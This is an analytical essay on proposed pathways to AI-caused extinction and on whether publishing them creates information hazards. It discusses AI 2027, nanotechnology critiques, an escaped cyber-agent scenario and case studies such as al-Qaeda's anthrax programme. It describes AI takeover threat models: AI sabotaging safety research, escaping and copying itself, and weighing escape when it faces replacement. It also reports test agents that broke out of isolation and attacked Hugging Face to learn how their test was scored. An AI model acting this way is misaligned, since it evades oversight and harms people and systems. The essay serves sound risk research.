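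Another reader doubted that the AI would need to hide its robots. Companies would buy machines that could run factories and data centres, and would help with whatever the machines couldn't yet do. People might then build the entire infrastructure themselves for commercial reasons, as they do in several of Critch and Tsimerman's stories. This seems more believable than a secret robot army because it doesn't require the AI to deceive anyone at the start. The construction would also be slow and public, so people would have a long time to notice how little the machines still depended on them.

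An AI could avoid the problem by keeping some people alive to work for it. The takeover might be permanent, but humans wouldn't go extinct while the AI needed those workers.

### The dispute over nanotechnology

The same essay explains why molecular nanotechnology has appealed to people who expect AI to kill everyone quickly. The engineer Eric Drexler championed the idea of factory-like machines small enough to assemble materials molecule by molecule. Such machines might build copies of themselves, so their numbers could grow exponentially. An AI that had them could work in secret, strike everywhere at once, and do without human maintainers. If such machines are possible, they would remove nearly all the obstacles that RAND described.

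Yudkowsky has often used this example, calling the machines "diamondoid bacteria". He offered it as a lower bound on what a superintelligent AI could do, meaning that the AI's real plan would be at least as good. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), titotal, a computational physicist who simulates matter at this scale, checked the example. titotal claims no special expertise in this kind of nanotechnology, but consulted a professor who knows the experimental side.

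Yudkowsky seems to have invented the phrase, since titotal couldn't find it in the scientific literature. "Diamondoid" alone is a real term for a family of strong, cage-shaped molecules. The closest thing to a serious attempt to build Drexler's machines was the Nanofactory Collaboration, which started in the early 2000s. Its members wanted to place individual molecules by mechanical force, then assemble complicated structures, then make many at once, and finally build a factory that could copy itself. They hoped to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to sell nanofactories by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, they published only theory and computer simulations. titotal thought the engineering problems might be impossible to solve in practice.

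The project's failure to meet its schedule is fairly weak evidence about what AI could do, because a small group ran it with much less money than they wanted. The physical objections are more relevant, since they would also apply to an AI. Another essay, *grey goo is unlikely*, examines the features that are supposed to make tiny self-copying machines better than living cells. Most 3D printers work by melting material, which is a problem at such a small scale because large temperature differences don't last. A machine made mostly of something rare would also have difficulty getting enough of it to copy itself. Even the growth of algae and bacteria is often limited by a shortage of iron.

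Several readers of titotal's post thought it had missed the point. One complained that it mainly examined what human researchers might achieve in the near future, when the question was what a superintelligence could do. titotal replied that the post was meant only to investigate one method Yudkowsky had proposed, not to debunk AI risk as a whole. Another reader asked what, other than physical difficulty, could count as evidence that a superintelligence can't do something. If physical difficulty doesn't count, no discovery about the world could make a proposed method less plausible.

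Other readers argued that diamond was never essential. Living cells are already tiny machines that copy themselves, and an intelligent designer might improve on them in ways that evolution couldn't. One reader took "diamondoid bacteria" as shorthand for any such combination of biology and engineering. This is a reasonable defence of the broader idea, but it replaces a specific claim that a physicist can check with a much looser one that hardly anyone can. It also makes the example less impressive, because machines closer to ordinary life might share more of its limitations.

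titotal had a separate complaint about the phrase itself. It sounds scientific, so a curious reader who searches for it and finds nothing will assume that somebody made it up. At least one prominent critic had already cited it as a reason to dismiss worries about AI. A similar argument broke out over a popular explanation that living cells are weak because something like static cling holds them together. A critic who works on the physics of crystals objected that proteins have a backbone of strong chemical bonds, with weaker forces holding the folds in place, and offered a two-sentence version that was accurate and about as easy to follow. The person defending the explanation replied that the extra accuracy added nothing to an account of how people would die. But listeners who can't judge nanotechnology may reasonably judge its advocates by the chemistry they can look up.

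### When refuting one method should matter

Commenters on the post disagreed about whether people should worry less about extinction if titotal was right and these machines will never work. They used a ship as an example in their arguments.

In the analogy, Alice keeps saying that the ship will sink because its boilers are going to explode. When an expert explains that the boilers are fine, she says that the ship will hit a sandbar instead. The commenter who proposed the analogy thought that Alice might still be right, but that her listeners should trust her prediction somewhat less. Someone else replied that the real theory was sabotage, and that an exploding boiler was just one possible answer to people who had asked how anybody could sabotage a ship. The first commenter objected that if Alice gave that answer every time, its failure was still some evidence that the saboteur couldn't sink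 the ship.

A further argument was that if people proposed the ten clearest ways to sink the ship and none of them worked, everyone should be less worried. The failure of just one should therefore reduce the worry a little. This is nearly right, but the first failure may matter far less than the last. Suppose there are n possible methods and each independently has a probability p of being workable. The probability that at least one is workable is

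1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If an AI had ten independent methods, each with a 50% chance of killing everyone, the chance that at least one would work is 99.9%. Refuting one method lowers that to 99.8%. Refuting eight more lowers it to 50%, and refuting the last lowers it to zero. With only two methods at 30% each, the chance starts at 51%, and refuting one lowers it to 30%. These numbers are invented, and they assume that nobody has overlooked a method. Someone who thinks an AI would have many good options can therefore reasonably change their estimate very little when one is refuted, but they should change it more if critics keep refuting the others.

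The formula also assumes that the methods fail for unrelated reasons, which they often don't. If molecular machines fail because of something peculiar to the chemistry of diamond, other methods are no less likely to work. But if they fail because any new technology takes years of physical experiments, the same delay would affect most other things an AI might invent. Similarly, RAND's conclusion about nuclear weapons rests partly on how widely people are dispersed, which is a problem for every method that has to kill them one place at a time.

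How much an impossible method should change someone's mind also depends on why they believed in the danger. Someone who became worried because of diamondoid bacteria should become much less worried if those machines are impossible. But if they expect any superintelligent AI to find some way to win, they have lost only an illustration, although they may want to be more careful about the next example. It is inconsistent to treat a method as evidence while it looks sound and as a mere illustration once an expert has found a mistake in it.

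Nearly every route to extinction in which AI does the killing depends on machines that can maintain themselves, so this requirement deserves more attention than any particular weapon. The exception is an attack that leaves no survivors.

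## Whether the early steps of published scenarios have happened

If a pathway to extinction gives dates for its early steps, readers can check those steps before the extinction would occur. For example, if a scenario predicts that AI will automate computer programming by early 2027, readers can see then whether it has. Nobody can check a bare claim that AI could cause extinction until it is too late. Few published pathways give dates. The best-known exception is AI 2027, published in April 2025.

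### What AI 2027 predicted

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the scenario with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging. It follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain:

1. In 2025, AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, start doing useful but unreliable work.
2. By early 2026, AI makes progress in AI software 1.5 times as fast as people could manage alone.
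3. In 2027, AI automates programming and then research, improving itself until it is superintelligent by December. China steals a copy of one of the company's systems, which tightens the race between the two countries.
4. The company sees signs that its AI has goals of its own and is sabotaging safety research. A committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.
5. If they race on, people hand more and more decisions to AI, and robots build more robots until the machines can survive without people. In 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon.

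In a second ending, the company slows down briefly, switches to a safer design, and people survive.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in *AI 2027* that claims about the future are often frustratingly vague, and that very few people had even tried to describe a plausible path through the development of superintelligence. In episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI safety research, Lifland argued that a concrete scenario lets readers point to the step they reject, helps those who accept it decide what to work on, and is easier to finish than an abstract argument.

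Lifland accepted that detail makes a scenario less likely, and said the team had tried to make theirs as plausible as possible at their chosen level of detail. For example, they made themselves guess exactly what goals the AI would have, although they gave that guess a probability of perhaps 10 or 20%.

He also described a less obvious problem. Suppose something very strange has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the likeliest event will leave it out every month, but over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027 the chance that it happens at least once is

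1 − 0.97³³ ≈ 63%.

A story made only of likely events can be unlikely as a whole, because some strange events usually happen. Lifland thought AI 2027 probably had too few strange events, but every extra one would have given critics something to attack.

Yudkowsky and Soares took a similar risk in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which includes a fictional AI takeover. Some reviewers thought the story weakened the book. Their reaction matters to anyone who wants to persuade, but reviewers can judge only whether a takeover story seems plausible, which depends a good deal on what they already believe. Readers of AI 2027 could also judge only its plausibility at first, but a year later they could compare some of the scenario with actual events.

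Nobody can yet compare the scenario's ending with real events, and the team was much less committed to it than to the earlier steps. Lifland told AXRP that the biological weapon was just one mechanism they had picked, because they thought people would already have lost once hostile AI was running everything. He put the chance that such an AI would kill all humans at less than 50%, and said that many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. Keeping people alive would take very few of the AI's resources, so it might do so if it cared about them even slightly. On Lifland's estimate, extinction would therefore be less likely than not even if every earlier step happened.

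### How its authors graded it

In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario with what had happened. The AI Futures Project is the team's own organisation. It gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means that reality was on schedule and 0.5 means that it was moving half as fast. Overall, progress was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. Some of the results were:

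| What AI 2027 predicted | What happened |
|---|---|
| A score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| Annual revenue of $18 billion for the leading company | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| A valuation of $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI reached it by October 2025 |
| A lead of 3 to 9 months for the top American company | A lead of 0 to 2 months |

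In the scenario, AI goes from automated programming to superintelligence during 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between about 32 and 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

People who warn about extinction rarely publish so many predictions and then grade them, with a spreadsheet that anyone can check. But the 65% depends on several choices. One was to average the results by category, which gives a lower figure than averaging the 15 individual predictions (75%) or taking their median (84%). The team did this because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have counted for too much, which seems sensible.

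Another choice was which forecast to use for the length of programming tasks that AI can complete. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the team's forecasting model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve they originally published, which contained an error. A reader could call the prediction a success or a failure depending on which forecast they use.

The results without numbers are harder to interpret. The team admitted that some of their description of how companies train AI was already true in April 2025. A forecaster also has to decide how closely events must match the scenario to count as "on track".

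When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again in August 2026, it put progress at 70 to 90% of the predicted pace, and Kokotajlo used a figure of about 75%. The apparent acceleration may partly reflect a change in method, because the team had dropped the old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where the scenario had done badly. Dropping them makes sense for measuring how fast AI is improving now, but the new total isn't directly comparable with the earlier one.

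In the scenario, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together in mid-2026 and makes getting computing power a high priority. As far as the team could tell, this hadn't happened. This clear miss did not lower the 75%, because the percentage measures only the pace of events.

The biggest weakness of the method is probably that when a prediction comes true late, the team concludes that reality is following the scenario slowly. It would abandon the scenario only if events went in a different direction, and the team itself judges whether they have. Since August, its forecasts have also been conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible, so if a government slows AI down and superintelligence arrives in 2045, the forecast will not have been wrong. It is reasonable to forecast this way, but it makes the dates harder to refute.

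*Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025), an outside assessment, concluded that AI agents were behind the scenario's timeline. It checked the scenario after only three and a half months, about 13% of the time before AI was due to be fully self-improving. A reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* on the forum LessWrong raised the more basic objection that the team can grade predictions about revenue and test scores, but nobody can grade a claim that an AI system has safe goals until something goes wrong. The extinction argument depends far more on whether AI systems have safe goals than on revenue.

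In 2021 Kokotajlo published a scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like*, and Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that he had got nearly all of it right. The exceptions included a wave of AI-generated propaganda that never came, and American limits on chip exports to China, which came in 2022 rather than 2024. This record is a good reason to take his next scenario seriously, but a weaker one than it looks, because forecasters who were right are more likely to be remembered. The 2021 scenario also ended before anyone died, so its accuracy doesn't test predictions about how AI would kill people.

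### The curve behind the date

titotal, the physicist who examined Yudkowsky's nanotechnology example, also went through the computer model behind the scenario's dates. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, titotal called its structure highly questionable and found very little testing against real data.

One part of the model forecasts the *time horizon* of AI systems, which is the length of task they can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. The forecasters started with 15 minutes, for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. They gave a probability of roughly 40% to a curve on which the time horizon first doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for *all* the doublings, however many there are, is

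4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months.

So the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, wherever the curve starts. When someone ran the model with a starting point of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for superhuman programming was still mid-2026, although the median was 2035. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the 10% figure, which the forecasters originally treated as though they knew it exactly. They changed this in a later version.

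The forecasters said that publishing a flawed model was worthwhile because it shows people where the dates come from and lets them criticise it, as titotal had. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed the criticism but thought that titotal demanded too close a fit to past data in several places. Lifland's later comments give titotal some support. In 2025 his model gave December 2028 for superhuman programming, but he distrusted it and gave 2030 as his own median. In August 2026 he thought that 2030 looked more accurate.

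One bad input can also make a model fail even when the rest is good. The same LessWrong discussion gives the example of Ajeya Cotra's forecast of AI progress from some years earlier. Her estimates of company spending and the price of computing were close, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the real figure was about 200%.

Nobody could have settled the argument about the curve by grading the first year. Compare it with an ordinary curve that starts at 15 minutes and keeps doubling every 4.5 months:

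| Time since the start | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 40 months | about 120 hours | about 470,000 hours |

After a year, the two projections are so close that ordinary measurement error could hide the difference. After 40 months, one projects an AI that can do a few weeks of office work, and the other an AI that can do a job that would take a person more than two centuries of working days. So even if a scenario is nearly right about its first year, that may be little evidence that it is right about its third.

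titotal's criticism is about when the steps happen. If superhuman programming arrives in 2035, the rest of the pathway could still follow. But a later date would give people more time to prepare, and in AI 2027 the lack of time is much of the reason things go wrong. Lifland said the team tried to write a good ending in which people slow down for longer, and couldn't find one that seemed realistic.

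### A pathway without superintelligence

In June 2025, Dubber and Lazar described a pathway that needs much less capable AI and is meant to be more concrete than the usual accounts of loss of control. Many governments already use cyberweapons to threaten each other's electricity, fuel and water supplies. Some might want an AI agent that could plan and carry out attacks by itself, perhaps to retaliate if an enemy had destroyed the country's leadership. In their scenario, rivalry leads governments to deploy these agents before testing them properly. One escapes control and copies itself to computers in many countries, and people can never be sure they have removed every copy.

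Security specialists divide a cyberattack into seven stages. Dubber and Lazar argued that separate AI tools could already handle the first six with little or no human help. In the seventh, the attacker chooses an action and carries it out. They called autonomous decision-making at this stage "the weakest link". AI had done well in hacking competitions, but real networks are much messier. They thought a reliable system for directing the other tools was technically possible but did not yet exist. Somebody would also have to combine the tools into one agent.

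They considered three objections, that such agents would be too fragile, that defenders would notice them, and that governments could ban them. They partly accepted the first, since AI still fails in situations it wasn't prepared for. But they pointed out that the computer worms WannaCry and NotPetya did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017, even though neither could adapt.

Their pathway ends well short of extinction. They define a catastrophe by the size of the loss, with the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami at the lower end. They also argue that software, unlike a robot soldier, doesn't run out of fuel. But software needs electricity, so an agent that attacked a country's power supply would run into the maintenance problem that RAND described.

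### What happened in 2026

Dubber and Lazar named the missing pieces, so later events can be checked against their argument fairly easily. In April and May 2026, AI models completed a simulated network attack that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, uses to test them. This is evidence that one system can now link the stages of an attack, at least in a simulation. It is less informative about the weakest link, because the testers build the network and set the goal in a test of this kind.

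The second event, the break-in that Engagious described to its focus groups, was real. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a cyber test, the OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and was not part of the test. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, investigated and reported in August. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

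It is now hard to argue, as a sceptic could have a year earlier, that no AI system would choose a real target and pursue it without being told to. The agents also worked together in large numbers, which Karnofsky had only assumed in his argument about hundreds of millions of copies. OpenAI did not conclude that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

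But the agents seem to have been seeking information about a test, which is very different from seeking power over people. They weren't military agents built to attack power stations. OpenAI also moved to contain them after identifying them, whereas Dubber and Lazar's pathway requires an agent that people can't get rid of. By the definition used here, this was not a loss of control, because people had a clear way to regain it.

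The attack is also much better evidence for Dubber and Lazar's pathway than for AI 2027, in which the AI stays inside the company. Lifland told AXRP that escaping would usually be a bad plan, because the leading companies own most of the advanced chips and an escaped system would soon fall behind the ones still inside. People would also be more likely to notice it and unite against it as it spread. An AI that stayed inside and seemed trustworthy could end up advising the company and then the government. If he is right, a public break-in might make his scenario slightly less likely, since it gives people a reason not to trust an AI's advice.

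Lifland did mention cases in which escape might make sense, such as when an AI expects its developers to replace it with a system that doesn't share its goals, and so has nothing to lose. The two pathways are therefore compatible, but an event that confirms a step in one may have little bearing on the other.

### Which steps the evidence can reach

Both pathways depend on AI that can work for a long time without help, as do most others. Evidence that such AI exists therefore supports many scenarios, including ones that nobody has written. It also supports many futures in which nothing terrible happens, because people who expect AI to cure diseases and make everyone rich predicted better agents too.

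Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader gives a 5% probability to a catastrophe of the kind in AI 2027. If it is coming, there is a 90% chance that the early steps happen roughly on time. If it isn't, there is still a 60% chance. When the early steps do happen, the reader's probability should rise to

(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) ≈ 7.3%.

The increase is small because the reader already half expected those steps. If only 10% of the safe futures included those steps, the probability would rise to about 32%. The attack on Hugging Face may be closer to this case than good revenue figures are, since fewer people who expected AI to go well would have predicted the attack.

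AI 2027 has two endings, one in which almost everyone dies and one in which people survive. They share every event until the committee votes in late 2027, so the accuracy of the predictions for 2025 and 2026 can't show which ending is more likely.

Researchers still have good reason to concentrate on the early steps, because they can test for dangerous capabilities before any harm happens. Chin, who treats these capabilities as the hazards at the start of a chain, notes that AI companies' safety frameworks generally include such tests. In 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI developers, government institutes and universities, agreed on priorities for safety research. They thought researchers could now study loss of control more concretely, for example by testing whether AI systems copy themselves or resist being shut down. But they still considered assessing the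 risk of losing control to be much more a matter of prediction than an empirical science. They took the tests as early evidence about separate abilities, and thought current systems could not yet cause a full loss of control. They had met in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. The attack might have made them more worried about some of those abilities, but it wouldn't have let them measure the rest of the chain.

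People can watch for the conditions that a scenario's last steps require, even though they can't observe those steps in advance. In AI 2027, the AI waits about two years after becoming superintelligent because it wants to be sure it can survive without people. During those two years, the United States and China set aside special zones where robots build factories, power plants and more robots. Lifland said the team didn't feel strongly about the exact length of the delay.

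People would see it happening if the machines became able to maintain themselves, and everyone should then become considerably more worried. They should become less worried if the machines still needed human maintainers many years after AI became far better than people at research.

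## How a published pathway could help people cause harm

A published pathway can help careful readers watch for danger, but people who would welcome that danger can read it too. To do more harm because of it, a person must find it, want to hurt a great many people, and learn something new from it, such as an option they hadn't considered or a step missing from their plan. That knowledge must also make them more likely to try, or more likely to succeed if they try.

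Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has a 1% chance of attempting an attack and a 10% chance of succeeding if it tries, so the overall chance of a successful attack is 0.1%. A text that doubles the chance of an attempt raises the overall chance to 0.2%, even if it contains no useful information. A text that only doubles the chance of success if the group tries has the same effect. A text that doubles both raises the overall chance to 0.4%.

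A published pathway can also make an attacker less dangerous. A group that reads about a spectacular method may give up a simple one it could have carried out, such as a bombing. That would be good for its intended victims but not necessarily for humanity, because a bombing can't cause extinction and the spectacular method might, however small the chance.

A pathway is more useful to a murderous reader if it describes small groups, companies or governments that mean to kill, because people could attempt what it describes. A pathway in which an AI kills everyone for its own reasons leaves such a reader with little to do.

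Research on ordinary crime gives this mechanism some support. Clay Detlefsen, a dairy-industry representative, cites it in the Institute of Medicine's *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply* (2006). Ray Surette, who has studied copycat crime since the mid-1980s, argues that the media mostly affect how criminals commit crimes, not whether they want to. One group of copycats he describes already intended a crime and took their method from the media. But most copycats seem to be career criminals who steal property, and the research Detlefsen cites doesn't settle how media coverage and copycat crime are related.

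### Data, ideas, attention and templates

Bostrom sorts information hazards partly by what the reader learns from the text. A *data hazard* comes from specific information, such as the blueprint for a bomb or, in the bank robbery, the code for the side door. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, such as arriving while the guard is signing for the delivery. Sometimes just showing that something can be done is enough to create a hazard, as when the first nuclear bomb showed that such weapons were possible.

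An *attention hazard* comes from pointing to something that is already public. Everyone in town can see the bank's side entrance, but a newspaper article calling it the weakest point might still lead to a robbery. A *template hazard* comes from an example that people can copy, such as how a company organises its work or how an admired person behaves. A heist film shows how a gang divides up the jobs and may make its leader seem worth imitating.

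Removing the operational detail from a pathway mainly removes the data hazard. The remaining causal account can still give readers an idea, point them to a weakness and provide a model to copy.

Attention is the easiest of these to overlook. Bostrom explains that an attacker has to search through countless ways to do harm before choosing one. Defenders who concentrate on their worst vulnerabilities do part of that search for him, and the better they do it, the more useful their conclusions are to him. Independent reviewers of pathways to extinction would also help an attacker if they published their results. If they rejected nine pathways and passed a tenth, for example, he would know which one to read.

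Withholding a pathway can also be risky. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can make an enemy think it is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. The forum participant who claimed to have several plausible ways to end the world, but withheld them, also gave a faint signal that there was something valuable to find, though without indicating where to look.

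Bostrom deliberately did not assess how common or serious these harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. His categories of harm show that a causal account *could* help an attacker, but only actual cases can show that one has.

### What al-Qaeda learned from its enemies

The clearest case of an attention hazard may be a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, one of al-Qaeda's leaders, sent on 15 April 1999 to Muhammad Atif, the head of the group's military committee. The journalist Alan Cullison found it on a computer he bought in Kabul after the American-led invasion of Afghanistan, and the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* reproduces part of it. Zawahiri had been reading about biological and chemical weapons, and wrote that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". He said the enemy had done this by repeatedly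 expressing concern about how easy they were to make. The next month, he and Atif started a weapons programme.

Zawahiri may have been thinking of William Cohen, the American defence secretary, who held up a bag of sugar on television in November 1997 to illustrate the danger of anthrax. A photograph of Cohen with the bag was allegedly found in Afghanistan.

Attackers seldom explain where they got an idea, but Zawahiri did so in a private message to Atif, whom he had no obvious reason to mislead. The message is therefore good evidence that public warnings caught the attention of at least one very dangerous reader. It is much weaker evidence that al-Qaeda would otherwise have ignored these weapons. Osama bin Laden had already declared in 1998 that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a religious duty. Harmouch (2026) attributes the group's work on them to a longstanding ambition. George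 Tenet, a former head of the CIA, traced its interest to the 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, in which the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo used the nerve agent sarin. These accounts don't necessarily conflict, since ambition could explain why al-Qaeda wanted a terrible weapon and the warnings could explain why it looked at this kind. But a group with that ambition would probably have started reading about germs eventually.

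The message is also weak evidence that *detail* is dangerous. The warnings Zawahiri described were general claims that these weapons were simple to make from easily available materials. If those claims did harm, removing the method wouldn't have helped, because they contained almost no method. Anyone who cites the message as a reason to avoid causal accounts should be at least as worried about loud, vague warnings that terrorists could use AI to make weapons.

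Al-Qaeda soon found that the work wasn't simple. The programme had a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000, and Zawahiri thought that hiring a specialist would be the quickest and cheapest approach. The first scientist couldn't get what he needed and complained about the lack of money, and Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. The next had only a bachelor's degree. The invasion of Afghanistan forced the group to abandon its laboratory in late 2001. The warnings may well have made al-Qaeda more likely to try, but there is no sign that they improved its chances of success. However, the programme lasted less than two and a half years, and one with more money might have got further.

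### The milk paper

In 2005, Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University modelled what would happen if terrorists poisoned part of the American milk supply, and recommended ways to prevent it. They planned to publish the paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, but Stewart Simonson, an official at the Department of Health and Human Services, asked the journal to withhold it. According to CBS News, he called it a "road map for terrorists" and thought it gave too much detail about weak points in the supply.

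The journal delayed the paper for about a month and then published it without substantive changes (Check 2005, *Bioterror paper gets online*). The department still objected, but the Los Angeles Times' *Study Shows How Terrorists Could Use Milk to Kill* explains that it had no power to block unclassified research. The objection surprised Wein, who had briefed senior officials the previous autumn and heard nothing more, but he told Fox News in *Report Terrorists May Target Milk Supply* that the journal had been right to wait and listen.

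Bruce Alberts, president of the academy, defended the decision in a 2005 editorial, *Modeling attacks on the food supply*. In the extracts printed in Reason's *Bioterrorism*, he gave two reasons why publishing such work can make a country safer. Scientists whom nobody would have thought to ask may improve the defences or find mistakes. And if only government contractors do the analysis, in secret, the public won't know about real dangers and the government may badly misjudge them. He added that a simple internet search would turn up everything in the paper that could help a terrorist.

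His first reason gained some support almost immediately. While discussing the objections with the department, the academy learned that milk processing had improved since 2001, so the country might be safer than the paper estimated. Milton Leitenberg, an expert on biological weapons, disputed how easily terrorists could get the poison. Detlefsen thought Wein had also misunderstood how processing would affect the poison, and cited two studies that contradicted Wein. Detlefsen conceded that neither study was public, so part of what he saw as Wein's error came from the kind of secrecy he was defending.

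Detlefsen had a better reply to the claim that the information was already available. He said people who make this claim think only of organised terrorists and forget disturbed or misguided individuals who copy what they see in the news. An internet search helps only someone who knows what to search for, and more than 500 newspapers carried the story. He also said the industry had been working on the problem with the government since 2002, so nobody needed to alert it. Wein disagreed, and told Check he saw no real shift in the industry or the government towards guarding food against deliberate attack.

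There is no public record of anyone attempting the attack since. That is reassuring, but it is weak evidence about who was right, because an attempt could still be unlikely even if the paper had doubled the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the annual chance of an attempt was 1 in 10,000 without the paper and 2 in 10,000 with it. The chance of 20 years without an attempt would be 99.8% without the paper and 99.6% with it.

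The paper's best-documented consequence is that some dairy companies, as a defence, began pasteurising milk at higher temperatures or for longer. In 2014 Stasiewicz and colleagues studied whether this affected listeriosis, a food-borne infection that can be fatal. They estimated that annual deaths from contaminated milk would rise from 18 to 670 if the whole industry adopted the hotter process, according to Powell's post on a food-safety blog, *Responding to bioterror concerns by increasing milk pasteurization temperature*. *Listeria monocytogenes contamination of ready‐to‐eat foods and the risk for human health*, a European review, explains that the extra heat kills more of the harmless microbes that would otherwise compete with listeria if it got into the milk afterwards.

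Only some companies made the change, so the 670 deaths are a projection. But the example shows that a published pathway can hurt people without any attacker reading it, if it leads defenders to guard against a rare danger in a way that makes a common one worse.

### The drug-discovery paper

Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) warned in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* that people could misuse software that designs medicines. A drug-discovery company, where two of the paper's four authors worked, had tested this for a Swiss conference on new threats. According to Swoboda and colleagues, the software generated thousands of potential chemical weapons, some of them possibly deadlier than any known before.

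The argument over this paper was about how much it should contain, and no government seems to have tried to stop it. In *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, Ekins, one of the authors, recalls that they tried *Science* first and then went through several rounds of comments at *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The journal and its reviewers asked them to remove many of the details, even though they had used data and software that anyone could get.

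Those cuts dealt with the data hazard but not the others. Readers still learned that software built to avoid poisons can also look for them, and press coverage reached many people who would never have read the journal. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons*, the researchers hoped to raise awareness among people who develop such software. They also warned that "it only takes one bad apple" to cause actual harm, but they couldn't choose which of those developers would hear about the work.

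The publicity may have done some good. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the team later briefed the White House science office, and that Lentzos thought the work could be a useful starting point for policy. The team could have briefed officials without publishing, but Wein's experience suggests that officials find private warnings easier to ignore.

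von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, objected to the alarm itself. He called the threat an "unreasonable spectre" and remarked that the world already has enough chemical weapons. If he is right, the paper was less dangerous than its reviewers feared, and also less useful as a warning. A list of new poisons helps an attacker only if a shortage of poisons was the problem.

No public evidence connects this paper to an attack either, and that is no more informative here than it was for milk.

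### Counting the people who could act

In the forum exchange about withheld scenarios, the participant who favoured publishing guessed that 99.9999999% of the audience could never make one come true, even if they devoted their lives to it. That sounds like everybody. But if the audience is the whole world, the number of people left is

8,000,000,000 × 0.000000001 = 8.

Suppose reading the scenario adds one in a million to each of those eight people's chances of causing the catastrophe. Publishing it then adds 8 × 0.000001 = 0.000008 to the total risk. If reading it adds one in ten thousand instead, publishing adds 0.0008.

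Suppose also that publishing makes governments and companies more careful, and so lowers the probability of the same catastrophe by 0.0001. In the first case, publishing prevents 12.5 times as much risk as it creates. In the second, it creates eight times as much as it prevents. The risk created equals the risk prevented when the added chance per person is 0.0001 ÷ 8, or one in 80,000.

Hardly anyone could tell from a scenario whether it would add one in a million or one in ten thousand to a dangerous person's chances, and nobody has measured this. The number of people is just as uncertain. The forum participant surely meant only "almost everyone" by writing so many nines. With one nine fewer, 80 people could act, and publishing would do more harm than good if it raised each person's chances by more than one in 800,000. The safety benefit is also an assumption. If it were 0.000001 instead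 of 0.0001, publishing would do more harm than good even if it raised each person's chances by only one in a million.

Publishing a pathway may add only slightly to the chance that someone causes harm. The eight most capable people in the world would probably include heads of government, whose advisers may have thought of the scenario years ago. Reading it may therefore make them hardly any more likely to act.

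But the calculation treats people as either able to act or not, and al-Qaeda's leaders, who couldn't make a biological weapon, looked for somebody who could. A reader who lacks the right skills but has money or followers may therefore need to be counted too. The number of people able to act also depends on the tools they have, so it can grow long after the author has decided that publishing is safe.

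### Whether attackers lack information

A published pathway helps people most when they lack information, but they often seem to lack something else. Al-Qaeda had books and articles on biological weapons but couldn't recruit the specialists it needed. Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and equipment, but its 1993 anthrax attack in Tokyo failed. The Combating Terrorism Center adds that even American and Soviet weapons programmes, with large teams of experts, ran into serious difficulties.

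In *Contextual Factors Among Indiscriminate or Large Attacks on Food or Water Supplies*, Brainard and Hunter (2016) reached a similar conclusion from a much wider set of cases. They searched news reports and databases for incidents between 1946 and mid-2015, and found that opportunity, particularly access to a dangerous substance, was the key to most attacks carried out. However, a list of past attacks can't show how many people had access to something dangerous and never thought of using it.

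A randomised trial published in February 2026 tested this more directly. The researchers gave 153 novices a series of biology tasks in a real laboratory. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others could use only the internet. On the main outcome, 5.2% of those with AI succeeded, against 6.6% of those without it. The groups were about equal in size, so roughly four people succeeded with AI and five without it.

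The AI didn't noticeably help, and well over 90% of both groups failed. If novices gain so little from being able to question an AI model throughout their work, a few paragraphs about how a pandemic might start are unlikely to make them competent. Much of what they lacked was probably practical skill that people learn by working beside someone who has it.

That is moderately reassuring, but with so few successes, a trial of this size would miss a real doubling more often than not. The participants were also novices, whereas Bostrom was worried about readers with the right preparation, who may need only the idea. And the researchers told everyone what to attempt and measured whether they could do it, so the result doesn't show whether a text might lead somebody to choose such a task, which is the danger that Zawahiri's message illustrates.

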